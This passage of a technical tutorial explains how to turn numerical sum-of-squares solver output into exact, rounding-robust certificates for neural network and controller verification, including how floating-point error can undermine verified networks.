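To see why, we can write r as mᵀRm by dividing each of its coefficients equally among the matching entries of R. No entry of R exceeds ε in absolute value, so no eigenvalue of R is below −Mε. The corrected matrix Q + R therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and p = mᵀ(Q + R)m exactly.

For p = 2x² + 2x + 1, suppose the solver returns a matrix with rows (1.0002, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.9997). It represents 1.9997x² + 1.9998x + 1.0002, so the residual is

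r = 0.0003x² + 0.0002x − 0.0002.

Here M = 2 and ε = 0.0003, so the smallest eigenvalue has to be at least 0.0006. It is about 0.382, so the test succeeds. The correction R has rows (−0.0002, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.0003). Adding R gives the exact matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix is positive definite because its top left entry and determinant are both 1.

The required margin grows with the size of the matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues ran their first-order solvers with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If a coefficient is wrong by that amount, the smallest eigenvalue of a 231-row matrix must be at least 0.0231. The computer also rounds when it calculates the eigenvalue and the residual. This rounding doesn't matter when the eigenvalue is hundreds of times the residual, but a close result needs exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which allows for rounding.

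### Rounding to exact fractions

Solving the semidefinite program exactly is rarely possible. Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, cite a generic program with a 20-row matrix and 105 equations. Its optimal solution is a root of a polynomial whose degree is about 1.67 × 10⁴¹. They therefore start from a numerical solution and convert it into an exact one:

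1. Compute a numerical Gram matrix whose eigenvalues are well above zero.
2. Round each entry to a fraction.
3. Restore the identity by projecting the matrix onto the set of matrices that represent p. For each monomial, this means dividing the coefficient error equally among the entries that contribute to it.
4. Factor the result as LDLᵀ in exact arithmetic, where D is diagonal. This factorisation needs no square roots, so all the numbers remain fractions. If no entry of D is negative, the factors give a sum of squares with rational weights.

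Parrilo's quartic F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴ illustrates the projection. Suppose that after step 2, the entry for x₁² times x₂² is −1.97, the entry for the square of x₁x₂ is 2.95, and the others are correct. The first entry appears twice because the matrix is symmetric, so the coefficient of x₁²x₂² is −0.99 instead of −1. Subtracting 1/300 from each of the three entries changes their values to −148/75 and 221/75 and makes the identity exact again. The free parameter λ of the new matrix is 148/75, or about 1.97. The matrix is positive definite for every λ between about 0.77 and 3, so step 4 succeeds.

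Pythagoras' theorem gives a bound on how much rounding is safe. Let δ be the smallest eigenvalue of the numerical matrix, ε the distance from that matrix to the set of matrices that represent p, and τ the total change from rounding, with ε and τ both measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The two errors are perpendicular, so the final matrix differs from the numerical one by at most √(ε² + τ²). If this bound is at most δ, the final matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

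It helps to start far from the boundary. Solvers that have no objective to optimise usually approach the analytic centre, the matrix with the largest determinant among those allowed. For the quartic, the determinant is (2λ − 1)(10 − λ²) − 5, which is largest at λ = 2. Peyrl and Parrilo print the sum of squares for this matrix:

F = 5(x₂² − ⅖x₁²)² + 3(x₁x₂ + ⅓x₁²)² + (13/15)x₁⁴.

The two-square certificate at the start of this work used λ = 3, which is on the boundary. If a solver returned λ = 3.0001 instead, the matrix would have a negative eigenvalue.

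For a network, the certificate also contains multipliers. The equation multipliers can be any polynomials, so the user can round them freely and round each inequality multiplier to an exact sum of squares. σ₀ must then equal the claim minus all the multiplier terms, and the projection only has to repair the Gram matrix of σ₀. *On Exact Polya and Putinar's Representations* (2018) gives a framework for exact rational certificates of both constrained and unconstrained problems.

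When the program itself found the Lyapunov function, the user should also round the function's coefficients, hold the rounded function fixed, and solve again for the multipliers. This second program is convex, and its certificate is for a function with known, exact coefficients.

### When there is no margin

A bound at its optimum leaves no margin for numerical error. For example, the best lower bound on 2x² + 2x + 1 is ½. If the solver returns 0.50001, the corrected Gram matrix has rows (0.49999, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is −0.00002, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. No repair is possible because 0.50001 is not a lower bound on the polynomial.

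YALMIP's remedy is to solve the problem twice. The first run finds the best lower bound. The second has no objective and requires only a bound very close to the first, so the solver moves towards the analytic centre. The page's example code multiplies the first bound by 0.99999, which works because that bound is positive. Multiplying a negative bound by the same factor would raise it and make the second program infeasible, so subtracting a small amount is safer.

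In the running example, raising the upper bound from 1 + √2 to 1 + √2 + δ allows every eigenvalue of σ₀'s Gram matrix to increase by at least δ/7. The reason is that, with v for the vector of inputs and neuron outputs,

δ = (δ/7)(1 + ‖v‖²) + (δ/7)(6 − ‖v‖²).

The first term adds δ/7 to each diagonal entry, and 6 − ‖v‖² has its own first-level certificate. The matrix has five rows, so with residuals of 10⁻⁶ the eigenvalue test needs a margin of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Loosening the bound by δ = 0.000035 provides that margin.

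The optimal certificate also contains √2, which no fraction equals. Replacing √2 with 3/2 in its squares gives an exact proof of a bound only 0.0025 higher:

29/12 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x₁)² + ⅙[(3/2 − t₁)² + (3/2 − t₂)²] + ⅚(1 − x₁²) + ⅓(1 − x₂²) − ⅔(h₁ + h₂).

As before, tᵢ = 2yᵢ − zᵢ and hᵢ = yᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ). Anyone can check this identity by hand or have a proof assistant expand it.

The bound cannot be loosened if the claim has no slack. An example is (x² − 2)² = x⁴ − 4x² + 4 with the basis 1, x and x². The Gram matrix must be positive semidefinite, and if its entry for 1 times x² is a, its entry for the square of x must be −4 − 2a. At a = −1.9999 this diagonal entry is −0.0002, which is not allowed. At a = −2.0001 it is positive, but the block for 1 and x² has determinant 4 − a², which is about −0.0004. Only a = −2 works, so almost any rounding error makes the certificate invalid. This happens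 because the polynomial is zero at x = ±√2. Every square in a certificate must also be zero there, which forces the Gram matrix to have a zero eigenvalue.

Facial reduction removes such forced zeros by shrinking the basis. Here every square must be a multiple of x² − 2, so this polynomial replaces the three monomials, and the Gram matrix is the number 1. *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decomposition* (2020) finds the zeros symbolically and either solves the problem algebraically or restricts it to a subspace where rounding works. Stability proofs always need a simple version of this step, because V and V̇ are zero at the equilibrium. When the equilibrium is at the origin, the user leaves the constant monomial 1 out of the basis.

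In *Exact certification in global polynomial optimization via sums-of-squares of rational functions*, Kaltofen, Li and colleagues extend rounding to nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares. They write such a polynomial as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of squares with rational coefficients.

### Certificates that tolerate errors

Lee, Papp and Varga (2025) call rounding highly non-trivial in general, especially if the equations are ill-conditioned or the solution is close to the boundary. Their alternative builds on Davis and Papp (2021). *Dual Certificates and Efficient Rational Sum-of-Squares Decompositions for Polynomial Optimization* uses a vector from the dual program as the certificate. Each vector certifies a range of polynomials, so a vector with a small error usually still certifies the intended one.

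Without constraints, the method works as follows. The user rounds the dual solution to a positive definite moment matrix A with rational entries, then looks for a second matrix W of the same moment form such that

p = mᵀA⁻¹WA⁻¹m.

Matching coefficients gives a square system of linear equations for the entries of W, which a computer can solve exactly. The identity therefore holds for whatever A the user chose, and the only remaining check is that W has no negative eigenvalues. If it has none, A⁻¹WA⁻¹ is an exact Gram matrix of p. The method replaces the projection step, but it still cannot create a margin if the claim has none.

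### Extra checks for sampled programs

In a sampled program, errors arise before the solver starts. A numerically computed sample z lies only close to the variety, so a polynomial h that is zero on the variety may have a small nonzero value η at z. If the true certificate is p = F + λh, then p(z) and F(z) differ by λ(z)η. For example, if λ(z) is 250 and η is 10⁻⁸, they differ by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A few steps of Newton's method in higher precision bring the sample closer to the variety.

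The program uses a tolerance to decide which singular values count as zero, both when it constructs its basis and when it tests rank. If it wrongly treats a singular value as zero while constructing the basis, it discards a direction, which only makes the certificate harder to find. In the rank test, the same mistake can make it accept too few samples as enough. The tolerance for that test should therefore be strict, and a user in doubt should add samples. With a fixed basis, each new sample adds an equation, so a correct bound stays the same while an unsupported one usually gets worse.

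Exact samples avoid both problems. For rotations of the plane, the parameter t = ½ gives c = 4/5 and d = 3/5, which satisfy c² + d² = 1 exactly. For a ReLU network, every floating-point weight is a fraction, so rational inputs give every neuron a rational value. The user can then compute the rank modulo a large prime that divides none of the denominators. That rank never exceeds the true one, so if it reaches the known dimension D, the samples are poised. For a network with two inputs and one layer of ten neurons, D is 955 at half-degree 2.

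The safest check is to turn the sampled answer back into an algebraic identity, which makes the samples irrelevant to the proof. In the rotation example of Cifuentes and Parrilo, the program returned F = (2c + 1)². Writing the claim's polynomial in full gives

4c − 2ad − 2bc + 3 = (2c + 1)² − 2(c² + d² − 1) − 2d(a − d) − 2c(b + c).

The last three terms vanish on every rotation matrix. To confirm this from the original equations, set h₁ = a² + c² − 1, h₃ = ab + cd and h₄ = ad − bc − 1. Then

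a − d = dh₁ − ch₃ − ah₄ and b + c = ah₃ − bh₁ − ch₄,

and c² + d² − 1 = h₁ − (a + d)(a − d). The result is an ordinary certificate with equation multipliers.

In general, the user makes F exact, then looks for polynomials λⱼ with p − F = Σλⱼhⱼ. Because the λⱼ can have any sign, the user can find them by solving linear equations, without a semidefinite program. ReLU networks are simpler because replacing each yᵢ² by yᵢzᵢ reduces p − F to its normal form. If any small terms remain, the user can absorb them into the Gram matrix as before.

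The conversion can fail for a correct F if the equations omit a relation, as with ReLU(ReLU(x)). The user then has to add the missing relation. If the equations are unknown or too large to write down, the conversion isn't feasible, and the proof depends on the quality of the samples.

### The network on the computer

Even an exact certificate is a proof about a network that calculates with real numbers. An actual network rounds after almost every operation, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

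A network with two neurons could compute h = ReLU(x + 10⁸) and y = ReLU(h − 10⁸) for inputs x between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic y equals x, and an SOS program can prove this. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the network outputs 0 for every input.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack two kinds of verifier. For a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, they found inputs to a pretrained network that contradict the verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier, which may return "unknown", to give wrong results.

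Their counterexamples for the pretrained network start from synthetic inputs rather than the original test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. It also cites evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks can fail on quantised ones, which store their numbers with fewer bits, so a proof has to match the number format in which the network runs.

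The simplest way to protect an SOS proof against rounding error in the network is to require a larger margin. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Barring overflow and underflow, a weighted sum of 784 inputs between 0 and 1 is then wrong by at most about 0.00005 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and bias. ReLU adds no error. Interval arithmetic can carry these errors through the layers to give a bound E on the total error in the difference between two scores. The user then has to prove that the difference is below −E instead of below zero, which does not change the size of the program. If E is too large, the user can add an error variable e for each weighted sum, with η² − e² ≥ 0, where η bounds that sum's error, but this adds one variable per neuron.

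The extra margin is not enough for a controller, because the decrease that a Lyapunov proof guarantees shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, while rounding errors may not. Close to the equilibrium, these errors can be larger than the decrease, so the proof shows only that the state reaches a small region around the equilibrium.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
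|---|---|---|
| The solver finds no certificate | The claim is false, the degree is too low or the encoding is too loose | Minimise the bound, run the network on the average input from the moment matrix, then add constraints or split into cases |
| The solver stops with a numerical error | No strictly feasible matrix exists, or the variables have very different scales | Remove neurons with a fixed sign and rescale the variables |
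| The program proves a claim that a test run refutes | The encoding excludes real behaviour | Substitute recorded network values into every constraint |
| A Gram matrix has a tiny negative eigenvalue | The bound is at its optimum | Loosen the bound slightly and solve again without an objective |
| The residual is too large for the eigenvalue margin | The solver's tolerance is too loose | Use a tighter tolerance or an interior-point solver |
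| Rounding fails at every precision | The polynomial is zero somewhere on the set | Shrink the basis by facial reduction, or prove a weaker claim |
| A sampled bound gets worse as samples are added | The samples were not poised | Add samples until the rank stops growing |
| A sampled certificate fails on a new network run | The samples missed a piece of the variety | Choose which neurons are on and sample each required piece |
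| A correct sampled certificate has no algebraic identity | The equations omit a relation | Add the relation as an equation |
| The running network violates an exact proof | Floating-point rounding | Add a bound on the rounding error to the margin |
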